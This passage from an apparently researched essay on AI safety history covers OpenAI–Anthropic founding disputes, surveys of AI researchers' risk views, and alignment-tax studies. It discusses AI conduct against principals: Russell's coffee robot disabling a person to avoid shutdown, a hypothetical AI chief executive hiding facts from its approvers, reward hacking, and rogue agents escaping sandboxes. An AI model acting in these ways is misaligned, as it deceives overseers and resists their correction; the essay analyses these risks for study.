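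The emails also show that fear of a rival soon became a reason to hurry. On launch day Altman heard that DeepMind planned to make large counter-offers to OpenAI's whole staff. OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked them to promise to ignore other bids. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". By December he wondered whether making OpenAI a non-profit had been a mistake, because it reduced the sense of urgency. He left the board in February 2018. OpenAI, which was his opponent in court when it gave this account, says he had decided that Google needed a serious competitor and that he would build it himself.

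Some of OpenAI's founders worried about each other as well as Google. In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk that a structure he wanted could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They wrote that OpenAI was supposed to prevent an AGI dictatorship, so it made no sense to create a structure that could let him become a dictator. They also asked Altman whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

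In its charter, published on 9 April 2018, OpenAI tried to address the danger of a race to build AGI. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

No other major developer had made such a promise, and keeping it would have been very expensive. But OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival shared its values, took safety seriously and was close enough. It would have to admit that a rival was both ahead and trustworthy just when its own investors and staff had most to lose. There is no public record of OpenAI standing aside under this clause. Reuters reported that OpenAI's board asked Amodei about merging with Anthropic during Altman's brief removal in November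 2023, and that he declined. A merger would have ended the competition between the two companies, but the board did not publicly link the idea to the charter.

### Anthropic

The assist clause was one of the things that divided OpenAI's leaders before Anthropic existed. The journalist Kevin Roose interviewed more than 150 people and obtained internal messages for an account published in The Atlantic in September 2026. *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, Long's Chinese summary of that account, describes the negotiations over Microsoft's $1 billion investment. Amodei, who became OpenAI's vice-president of research, insisted that Microsoft must not be able to veto a future takeover of OpenAI, since a takeover was the most likely way to carry out the promise to assist. Altman told him that Microsoft would not agree, but Amodei did not accept this explanation.

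Trust had been failing since 2017, when OpenAI was short of money and discussed a plan called "Countries". QbitAI's *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), another summary of Roose, says the plan began as an international partnership to develop AGI and share the benefits. It became a scheme in which countries including the United States, China and Russia would compete to pay for priority access. Brockman and Sutskever reasoned that governments would eventually take AGI from private companies anyway. Amodei warned in an email that December that the plan would worsen an arms race and could lead to human rights abuses. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but never considered selling AGI to any country.

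Later quarrels concerned honesty and money. During the private test of GPT-3, Altman gave Amodei a list of approved customers, and Amodei said he then discovered a longer one. He also thought that OpenAI broke its founding promise to work free from the need for financial returns when it turned commercial. Hao (2026), in *《今こそ知りたい！》上場間近のAI企業･アンソロピック､設立のきっかけとなった｢オープンAIの内紛｣とは？*, traces the departure to a deep conflict with Altman over the safety of superintelligent AI. Roose puts more weight on distrust. The two explanations overlap, because someone who thinks safety depends on the builders' choices will care a great deal whether the builders are honest. Ordinary rivalry could have produced many of the same quarrels, and much of the testimony comes from people with a stake in one company or the other.

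Amodei and six colleagues announced their resignations at a staff meeting in December 2020. They had already been planning a company to train large models of their own. In a private chat group, they had discussed which researchers to take, where to find money and how many specialised chips they would need.

Amodei had also done more than most people to make such models powerful. In 2017 he wrote "Big Blob of Compute", a 26-page internal paper arguing that machine intelligence was essentially a matter of scale, so bigger models would be cleverer. The paper helped push OpenAI towards large language models, and his team later measured how performance improved with size. This is a more direct example of a safety-minded researcher speeding up AI than anything Altman attributed to Yudkowsky, because Amodei argued for a method that worked.

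Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains why he thinks building AI could still reduce the total risk. He believed that the odds of disaster depended on how builders trained their models, looked inside them, guarded them against misuse and held them back when something seemed wrong, though people often talked as if the odds were fixed. A careful company could therefore lower the risk from everyone's models by publishing safety methods that others could use, informing the public, and starting what he calls a race to the top. He claims that the overall risk would be lower with Anthropic than without it. He admits that a company has more influence when it leads, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

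We can illustrate what the claim requires with invented numbers. Suppose that only the first very powerful system matters, and that without the careful company it would have a 20% chance of causing a disaster. Suppose also that the careful company would have a one-in-four chance of getting there first, and that its system would then have only a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Its share of the total risk is 2.5% (0.25 × 10%). The other developers get there first three times in four, so the total stays below 20% only if the risk from their systems is below about 23.3% (0.75 × 23.3% is about 17.5%). If extra competition leaves them so little time for safety that their risk rises above that figure, the careful company has made the world more dangerous. If they copy its methods and their risk falls to 15%, the total drops to 13.75%. Amodei believes that the benefit of other developers copying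 safer methods outweighs the harm from extra competition. He cites Anthropic's record, including occasions when it gave up revenue or much of its lead, but he is judging his own company.

Some former allies are no longer convinced. By November 2026, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) was describing a bitter split between a $1 trillion company and the safety movement that had helped create it.

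### Would AI have arrived later without them?

Altman defended himself in 2015 by saying that somebody would build AGI whatever he did. Much of the technology's development supports him, because it did not depend on Yudkowsky's warnings. Karnofsky and Tallinn record Tallinn's remark in 2011 that Google was already working on AGI. The image-recognition program AlexNet, which Sutskever helped to create at the University of Toronto, convinced many researchers in 2012 that large neural networks worked. Google's engineers published the transformer, the design behind OpenAI's GPT models, in 2017.

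But Fortune (2025) reports that Altman has also said it is "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that people were afraid to talk to him about it. In such a small field, one investor or a dozen recruits could make a real difference. Even if others would have built it anyway, they might have done so later, and a delay of three years would matter greatly to someone who thinks that safety research needs three more years.

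The argument also became truer each time someone acted on it. The safety community helped DeepMind get its first funding. Fear of Google's control of DeepMind helped create OpenAI, and OpenAI's conduct then gave Anthropic's founders a reason to leave. Each new company could point to the existing ones as proof that abstaining was useless. Yudkowsky is hardly to blame for this whole chain of events, since he had urged builders to solve the safety problem first.

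The founders did bring safety researchers into their companies. A significant part of Legg's job at DeepMind was leading its safety work, and OpenAI's tax return for 2016, when it had 52 employees, lists building a safety team among the year's achievements. These teams gave safety researchers access to advanced models and to colleagues who would listen. They also made the companies more attractive to talented people who might otherwise have stayed away from AGI, and some of them, like Amodei, also worked on capabilities.

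Without DeepMind and OpenAI, AGI might have been left to builders who worried less about its dangers. In 2016 a New York Times journalist told Musk's office that Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, had called Musk's fears "hysterical". If Musk's account of Page is accurate, Google's co-founder was even less worried. Yet Google bought DeepMind, and OpenAI came to depend on Microsoft's money. The new companies therefore did not keep the technology away from the large firms, though they did put people who worried about it inside those firms or in business with them.

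Groups with no connection to the safety community would provide better evidence on timing. If they were independently training ever larger language models by 2018 or 2019, the warnings probably changed little. If they began only after OpenAI had shown that the method worked, OpenAI made these models arrive sooner. The many copies of GPT-2 cannot settle this, because the people who made them already knew what was possible. Internal budgets and research plans from Google and Facebook might show whether those companies started independently.

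Funding records could show whether DeepMind had other willing investors in 2010, and interviews with early employees could show how many would have worked on AGI elsewhere. Whether safety-minded founders made AI safer is a separate question. To judge that, researchers would need to compare how the founders' companies and other developers acted under similar commercial pressure, especially when precautions were expensive.

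## How do AI researchers respond when the case for safety is put to them?

Legg and Amodei were worried about AI before they founded their companies, but most AI researchers had no history of such worry. Safety-minded people often had only a vague idea of how these researchers would respond to the case for safety. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford University, presented that case to 97 AI researchers individually.

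### The Gates interviews

Gates found 92 of the interviewees among people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine-learning conferences, and picked the other five on recommendation. About two-thirds worked only in universities, and 38 were doctoral students. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates first asked whether AI would ever be able to do all the jobs that people do now, including running a company, and if so when. Two arguments followed:

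- Highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and this is dangerous. Gates described an AI chief executive with orders to maximise profit without exploiting people, running out of money or causing side effects. Designers find it hard to turn such wishes into mathematics.
- Highly intelligent systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off, and this is dangerous. If the AI chief executive needs a person to approve its plans, it may leave awkward facts out of its memo.

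At some point in their conversations, 55 of the 95 researchers (58%) who gave a view on the first argument called it valid, and 55 of the 91 (60%) who responded to the second called that one valid. Thirty of those who accepted the first had never heard of AI alignment, the field that studies the problem, so the argument could persuade people new to the subject. But at least 18 of the 55 who accepted the first argument also rejected it at another point in the same conversation. Of the 68 academics who gave a view on both arguments, 44% accepted both.

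Many sceptics expected developers to solve the problem in the normal course of their work, to catch faults in testing, or to avoid giving a machine such a badly chosen goal. Some pointed out that people's aims often conflict too, and that societies cope with this. Seventeen were more worried about people misusing AI than about AI pursuing the wrong goal.

Whether the researchers expected human-level AI at all also mattered. Thirty said at some point that it would never come, but nine of these also gave a date. Two said within 50 years, three said 50 to 200 years, and four said more than 200, which is hardly different from never for anyone deciding what to work on next year. In the four of these nine transcripts that Gates's team checked, the date came later in the conversation, which suggests a change of mind.

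In late July Gates emailed the 86 interviewees who had not already agreed to publication of their transcripts, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new in their work. That is a striking result for a single conversation with a stranger. But the question about beliefs did not cover what had changed, or in which direction. People who had accepted the first argument were less likely to report a lasting effect than people who had not, so the 51% can't simply be the share who were persuaded.

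Interest in safety work did not predict later action. Of the 55 people who discussed whether they would work on alignment, 13 were potentially interested, though almost all wanted to learn more, or needed a specific research question or some incentive. None of the 13 later reported doing anything new, and the 12 people who did had either said no or not answered. With such small numbers this may be chance, and we don't know what the 12 did.

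The interviews had no comparison group, and one person did most of the sorting of answers into categories. Gates also tended not to ask about safety work when an interviewee seemed unconvinced or frustrated. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), Gates explains that the 11 interviewees it covers had answered a cold email and were paid. Gates thought that the relationship between interviewer and researcher affected the outcome, much as it does in therapy, and that established researchers had more settled views and needed a longer dialogue. That fits Muehlhauser's failure, ten years earlier, to persuade Goertzel or Wang, who had spent years on their own designs for AGI.

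### Readings and everyday conversations

Gates and a colleague also ran a small pilot study of introductory readings on AI safety. They asked 28 randomly selected conference authors how much they liked and agreed with each item and how informative it was. According to *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* (2022), a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt came first, followed by a talk by Gates and an article by Sam Bowman, another machine-learning researcher. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy did worst, although they were popular with effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good it can and has funded much AI safety work. Respondents wanted to hear from other AI researchers and to see empirical evidence. They disliked philosophical approaches and an emphasis on fear or human extinction.

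The study measured approval rather than persuasion. One reader objected that Steinhardt's posts hardly mention alignment and make no explicit claim about human extinction, so a typical researcher would probably enjoy them and carry on as before. If so, the researchers' complaint was about the content, and better presentation won't remove it. Another reader suspected that the author's standing mattered, since people may call an argument deep when it comes from someone they respect and speculative when it comes from a stranger. The pilot could not separate these explanations because the items differed in author, style and claim at once.

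Marius Hobbhahn reached similar conclusions from his experience as a student in Tübingen, Germany. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations, mostly with doctoral students and some of them very short. Most people were more open than he had expected. They took him less seriously when he began with human extinction and were more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as the difficulty of seeing how a neural network reaches its answers. The few professors he spoke to were quicker to dismiss the subject. Even people who agreed that the problem was serious and knew how they could help "rarely change their actions". This is one person's recollection, and he was promoting the cause, but he is frank about its limits.

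Hobbhahn explains that doctoral students have to publish, and that in 2022 a student who moved into AI safety risked having papers rejected and not being taken seriously. Some instead described their existing research in words that made it sound like safety work, as Hobbhahn admits he did himself. He had the most success when he suggested a safety problem close to what the person already did. For example, someone who trained systems by reward could study how to design better rewards. He knows of people who entered the field because of their conversations with him. He also came to think that sympathetic academics were useful even if they never changed subject, since they review papers and decide on funding.

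### Surveys, and who answers them

A more direct way to test persuasion is to ask people's opinions before and after they read something. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, did this with AI researchers, engineers and graduate students. Each participant read one of four texts, assigned at random. Three were warnings, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a Wired article that did not mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but the rise was small enough that it could have been due to chance, and the four groups responded similarly. Only 87 people completed this stage, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

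Field's 111 respondents fell into two broad camps. One saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. The other saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The camps also disagreed about how soon anyone should build AGI.

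Most respondents (77% in the detailed results, 78% in the paper's summary) agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But 43% thought such risks were generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, and respondents could agree that researchers should be concerned without committing to change their own work.

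The survey also tested knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for Bostrom's claim that machines with different goals would share some aims, such as staying switched on. In the detailed results, 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. The paper's summary describes the 21% as the share who had heard of it at all. People who knew the term were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. But the correlation was weak (−0.23), and it may run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Unfamiliarity also doesn't explain LeCun's scepticism, since he knew the idea and rejected it.

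People who care about a subject are more likely to answer questions about it, and few AI researchers answered any of the recent surveys. In an earlier survey, AI Impacts, an organisation focused on existential risk, asked researchers to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, read the questions and declined to take part because he thought they assumed the view of AI "doomers".

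O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, share that criticism. They instead asked respondents an open question about the one thing that most worried them about AI. Only 3% named existential risk. More named malicious use, misuse, misinformation and jobs. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, adds that the share was about the same in universities and companies. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who opened the survey, but the team analysed answers from just over 4% of those invited.

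*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports a newer set of interviews, which focused on AI systems that do AI research. The 25 interviewees included 11 current or former research scientists at frontier developers.

| Survey | Invited | Took part | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | About 20,000 | 2,778 | Half put the chance of extinction or similar at 5% or more |
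| O’Donovan and colleagues, summer 2024 | 99,516 | 4,260 | 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry |
| Field, published 2025 | 1,090 | 111 | 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks |
| Field and colleagues, August–September 2025 | 182 | 25 | 20 of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks |

A person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about misinformation, so the first two results need not conflict. The small interview study is the least representative, because seven of its participants had published on closely related subjects and ten came through personal recommendations and contacts from a training programme for safety researchers. It still shows what people who saw the danger expected to happen. One professor predicted that once human researchers became the bottleneck, companies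 would try to remove them "by all means". A start-up founder said that the laboratories had to raise another $20 billion every year, which made it expensive to hold back a model. The participants disagreed about whether governments should set firm limits, though nearly all favoured more openness.

Concern was also high in a late 2025 study of 272 experts that used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the panel gave 18 of 24 risks a greater than 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if developers and governments carried on as usual. The study counted a financial loss of over $100 billion as catastrophic, which is far short of extinction. None of these surveys followed the same researchers over time or checked whether worried people worked differently from their colleagues.

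### LeCun's dispute with Russell and Bengio

The best-known sceptic is Yann LeCun, who was chief AI scientist at Facebook (now Meta). In a 2019 article, "Don't Fear the Terminator", he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. In their view, humans have that desire because they evolved as social animals, and a machine will lack it unless somebody builds it in. Bostrom had also separated intelligence from goals, but LeCun found the idea reassuring.

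Russell, who wrote a standard AI textbook, replied that a machine can be dangerous without any such desire. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the Facebook exchange. Russell imagined a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. It gets a reward of 1 for delivering a cup, but there is a probability p that a person nearby will switch it off first. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − p. If it can disable the person without losing any reward, its expected reward is 1. So it disables the person however small p is, with no hatred and no survival instinct. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation" in a passage that the French site Parlons Futur reprinted.

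Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks at the University of Montreal, asked LeCun to respond to this point. LeCun answered that the robot would stop caring about its survival once it had delivered the coffee. He thought that only an extraordinarily foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, or leave out a way to add new ones later. He added that if a machine did go wrong, a second machine built to defeat it would win if the two had similar computing power.

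The same arithmetic shows when these answers work. If the robot loses c from its reward for disabling anyone, it will leave the person alone whenever c is greater than p. If p is 1%, a penalty worth just over a hundredth of a cup is enough. Now suppose the robot has to fetch a cup every day for 1,000 days, with a 1% chance each day that someone switches it off for good. It can expect about 99 cups if it leaves people alone and 1,000 if it disables them at the start, so the penalty has to be worth more than 901 cups. LeCun's safeguard still works, but the designer has to make the penalty far larger for a longer task and foresee every other way the robot could protect itself. Adding safeguards later is also difficult because, as Muehlhauser had told Goertzel, a machine with a fixed goal has a reason to stop people from changing it. Whoever builds LeCun's second machine must also make that machine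 safe.

Russell had shown that one kind of design is dangerous, and LeCun never denied it. They disagreed about whether competent people would build such a system, which no toy example can settle. Neither seems to have persuaded the other. Bengio and LeCun met again in June 2023, at a public debate in Toronto on whether AI research threatens humanity's existence. The audience vote shifted a few points towards LeCun's side.

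LeCun has not softened since. By October 2026 he had left Meta and was running his own company, AMI Labs, and he told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He blamed recent cases of rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test their models (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). Better sandboxes might well have prevented those incidents, but the leaks don't explain why the agents used them to get out. The developers who built the sandboxes were also among the best-funded in the world, which weakens LeCun's assumption that competent engineers will get the safeguards right.

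### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds

In 2018 LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton for their work on neural networks. In 2023 Bengio and Hinton began to warn that AI might escape human control, and both signed public statements about its dangers.

Hinton, who had worked for Google since 2013, announced his departure in May 2023. He told The New York Times that he had once expected machines smarter than people to be 30 to 50 years away or even further, but no longer thought they were that far off. He mainly credited what he had seen language models do. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, seemed to know far more than any person, although it had far fewer connections than a human brain. Hinton also reasoned that identical copies of a model can each learn something different and then share it all at once, which people cannot do. So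 an argument also helped change his mind, but it was one he had developed himself from working systems.

Hinton's exit from Google is weaker evidence of a change in a developer's practice. He was 75 and said he was getting too old for detailed technical work. He wanted to talk about the dangers without considering the effect on Google, and he said the company had acted responsibly. He told the newspaper that he consoled himself with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done the work if he hadn't. The doctoral student in Canada had given Shevlane the same reason for carrying on.

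The effect of argument is easier to tell apart from the effect of capable systems in Bengio's case. In 2019 he took Russell's point seriously enough to press LeCun for an answer, but he did not make the danger the centre of his own research until the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He had thought that human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now believed that it might arrive within a few years. He has since said that he had looked away from the arguments earlier, partly because he wanted to feel good about his work.

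Hobbhahn, too, found his conversations getting easier as AI systems improved, because people could now picture the problems he described. But LeCun, who saw the same models as Hinton and Bengio, considered language models a poor route to human-level intelligence, so the models' success gave him little reason to think the danger was close.

Of the three, only Bengio reorganised his research around AI safety. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit laboratory that aims to build AI systems without goals of their own.

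## Did safety measures prove as cheap as their advocates said?

Since 2016, some safety-minded researchers had been applying to the whole field the approach Hobbhahn tried in individual conversations. They hoped to turn safety into ordinary engineering problems and solve them with methods that builders would want anyway. Builders could then adopt the methods without accepting any argument about human extinction, provided the methods weren't much of a burden.

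The approach took shape in a paper by six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Two of them, Amodei and Steinhardt, had discussed MIRI's strategy with Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in 2013. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about "accidents", meaning harm that nobody intends and that results from poor design. They mentioned the fear of superintelligent machines with the wrong goals, but thought that dwelling on such extreme cases could make the discussion needlessly speculative. Their main example was an office cleaning robot, which could go wrong in five ways:

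- Side effects: it knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: it gets a reward for seeing no mess, so it disables its own vision.
- Oversight that is too expensive: it should throw away sweet wrappers and keep stray phones, but nobody has time to check every item.
- Unsafe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in offices turn out to be dangerous in a factory.

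Some of the problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" were old worries from the mailing lists. Ring and Orseau's delusion box is a case of reward hacking, and Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard's design was about distributional shift. But researchers could now test these problems on ordinary systems, and the paper suggested some experiments.

A year later, Christiano, Leike, Legg, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for overseeing AI systems with less human time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), they had people compare pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and trained the system to do more of what people preferred. It learned to play Atari games and control simulated robots, although people gave feedback on less than 1% of what it did. About an hour of human time was enough to teach it some complex new behaviours. The researchers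 concluded that the method reduced the work of human oversight enough to make it practical for the most advanced reinforcement learning systems.

### Four ways to pay for safety

The safety cost of a measure is the extra resources a developer needs to reach the same performance with the measure as without it. Suppose that safety training lowers a model's test score by three points, and that the developer would need 10% more computing to win them back. The safety cost is then that 10%, plus whatever the safety training itself used. A developer can pay in four ways:

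- Computing: the developer needs more chips, or more hours on them, to train the model or to run a safeguard alongside it.
- Lost ability: the model gets worse at tasks that have nothing to do with the danger.
- Time: staff have to build and test the measure, and the release may have to wait. Anthropic's delay to the training of a whole model in late 2026 is an extreme case.
- Forgone revenue or options: the developer turns customers away, or gives up other uses of its resources, as OpenAI would have done by keeping its 2023 promise of 20% of its computing for a safety team.

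Technical papers mostly measure lost ability. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts a model's score after safety training from its score before. *SAVeR²* (2026) does much the same for reasoning tests, but records zero loss if the score stays level or rises. Neither formula includes the expense of recovering the lost points, or the time and revenue a company might lose.

The losses from a safety measure also mean little unless we know how much safety it added, since a measure that does almost nothing usually causes small losses. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore starts with a safety target, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers on a given test, and measures how much ability a model loses in reaching it, or how much training computation that lost ability corresponds to. The result still depends on the training method and on which abilities the researchers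 test. Most of the measurements below fall short of this standard because they compare safety measures that reach different levels of safety.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The 2017 method grew into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers now use to turn language models into chatbots. GPT-3 had learned only to continue a text, so it often failed to do what users asked. When researchers asked it in French for a story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it wrote three more requests for stories. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into a set of models called InstructGPT. They worked in three steps:

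1. Contractors wrote good answers to users' requests. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate these answers, using about 13,000 requests.
2. The contractors ranked several answers to the same request, for about 33,000 requests. OpenAI trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.
3. The main model answered about 31,000 further requests. The reward model scored its answers, and a learning algorithm adjusted the main model so that it would score higher.

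The reward model keeps the human work manageable because, once trained on the rankings, it can score any number of new answers without anyone reading them.

The contractors preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, or 71% of the time when GPT-3 had worked examples to follow. The computing needed to run a model grows roughly with its number of parameters, so on these tasks RLHF meant OpenAI could give these users better answers for around a hundredth of the running cost.

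InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained with human feedback to follow instructions, initially did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests. These were SQuAD and DROP, which test reading comprehension, HellaSwag, which tests common sense, and translation from French to English. OpenAI then mixed text of the kind GPT-3 had first learned from into the third step of InstructGPT's training, reinforcement learning. This improved its scores on all four tests and lifted it above GPT-3 on HellaSwag, but it still did worse on the other three.

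OpenAI measured computing in petaflop/s-days. One of these is the work done in a day by a machine that performs a thousand trillion operations per second. For the largest model, the first step of RLHF took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the third took 60, which together equal about 1.8% of the 3,640 used in GPT-3's original training. That leaves out the reward model, the contractors' pay and failed experiments, although Ouyang and colleagues put the cost of data and all training runs at a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost. They warned that developers might not adopt a technique with a high "alignment tax", and presented RLHF as one with a low tax.

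But much of OpenAI's low-cost improvement was in usefulness. InstructGPT invented facts about half as often as GPT-3 in tasks such as summarising a document (21% of the time against 41%), which made it both safer and better for customers. It produced about 25% less toxic text than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, but no less without that instruction, and far more when asked for toxic text. The team acknowledged that InstructGPT usually followed instructions even when this could cause harm, and had not yet found out how much it would cost to make the model refuse.

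Anthropic's researchers first tried prompting models to be helpful, honest and harmless. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) found that this made small models worse at writing code but made models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters better at it. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) similarly reported "severe" alignment taxes, or losses of ability, for small models. After RLHF, the 13-billion and 52-billion models did better on general tests without worked examples and equally well on tests with them. Models that had already learned to program also became better at it.

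Helpfulness and harmlessness still conflicted. A reward model trained mainly to recognise helpful answers was much worse than chance at identifying harmless ones, and vice versa. Larger reward models were better at judging both at once. Bai and colleagues concluded that alignment had "essentially no cost to performance" and that developers had little reason to release models without it.

RLHF took little computing power from the start, and users immediately preferred the results. OpenAI needed some extra engineering to keep its models' test scores from falling, and never fully succeeded. For small models, the claim that RLHF did little harm to performance was false. Bai and colleagues pointed out that anyone who had studied only small models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about large ones. Likewise, results from their models might not hold for later ones.

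### What happened with reasoning models?

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first prominent model trained to reason at length before it answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, which did about as well as o1 on standard tests. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers could make such models safe without weakening their reasoning.

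The researchers used s1.1-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers. They tried two sets of examples. Each answer in DirectRefusal contains a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. The SafeChain examples have long chains of reasoning before the answer. The accuracy figures are averages over two mathematics tests and one science test.

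| Stage of training | Correct answers on reasoning tests | Harmful answers to harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After adding SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After adding DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Reasoning training had made the model much more likely to give harmful answers. Safety training with DirectRefusal almost eliminated them, but left the model worse at reasoning than it was before reasoning training. SafeChain lowered its reasoning score by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the harmful questions. Either kind of safety training took no more than 15 minutes on eight chips, so the computing bill was very small and did not reflect the loss in reasoning ability.

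The results varied between models. A model derived from DeepSeek's R1 lost only one point on the science test after SafeChain training, but the share of its answers that were harmful fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. Another model, LIMO32B, lost eight points and was no safer. Some of the harm measured was also trivial, as one of the questions that Huang and colleagues treated as harmful asked for a Spanish swear word.

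Huang and colleagues called the trade-off apparently unavoidable for developers who add safety training after reasoning training, but their experiment supports a narrower conclusion. They trained the model five times over on safety examples alone, without mixing in reasoning problems to preserve its existing abilities. A model trained on a thousand short refusals in a row will probably learn to reason less as well as refuse more. OpenAI ran into a similar problem with InstructGPT and reduced it by mixing in material from earlier training.

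Other researchers have since looked for ways to reduce the loss of ability that safety training can cause. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* treats this loss as a kind of forgetting and adjusts each training step to avoid changes that would, to a first approximation, make the model worse at general tasks. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reviews other remedies, such as freezing, during safety training, the parameters that matter most for reasoning. *SAVeR²*, which appeared in November 2026, first teaches the model to reason about safety. It then selects training examples of moderate difficulty and rewards answers that can be checked automatically.

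These methods help, but *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) found that earlier work of this kind usually still left a slight loss in performance. So the claim that alignment takes almost nothing away from performance failed when researchers applied alignment to reasoning models in the simplest way, and later engineering has made it only partly true. We can't tell from small open models how much performance a frontier developer gives up, since it can use much more data and make many more attempts.

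### Filtering what a model learns

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on the full data and some on filtered data.

Their filter worked in two stages. A simple program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of suspect words, and passed the other 92% or so without further checks. A small language model could then check the flagged 8% and select which to remove. This second stage used 0.83% as much computing as the training. The team could also skip it and remove every flagged document, which used less computing but lost more harmless text. For the final phase of training, the second stage cut the share of documents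 removed from 9.4% to 5%.

The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the dangerous topics, and just as well on general knowledge, common sense and reading. The gap on the dangerous topics remained even after much further training. This is especially useful for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and retrain.

The percentage should be even lower for a frontier model. Training compute grows with both model size and the amount of text, while filtering compute grows only with the amount of text. If a developer trained a model ten times larger on the same text, the percentage would fall to about 0.08%.

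The claim that filtering is cheap therefore held from the start, but only on a narrow measure and for fairly weak models. Filtering could still burden users and developers in other ways. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, so a biologist with a legitimate question might get a worse answer. They suggest that a company could give trusted users separate access to the missing material. A developer also has to choose the filter before training begins, and might have to repeat months of work to correct a bad choice. Filtering can't replace other safeguards, so a developer would have to pay for both. Several frontier developers have said that they filter their data, but when *Deep Ignorance* appeared none had published precise details of what they removed or how well it worked.

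*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports another change to the data that imposed little burden. Its researchers added artificial text about AI to the ordinary training mixture to encourage better behaviour, and saw only a marginal effect on general ability. Like Ouyang and colleagues, they argue that developers are more likely to use safety methods that impose little burden, and they count how hard a method is to put into practice as part of that burden.

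### The price of Anthropic's classifiers

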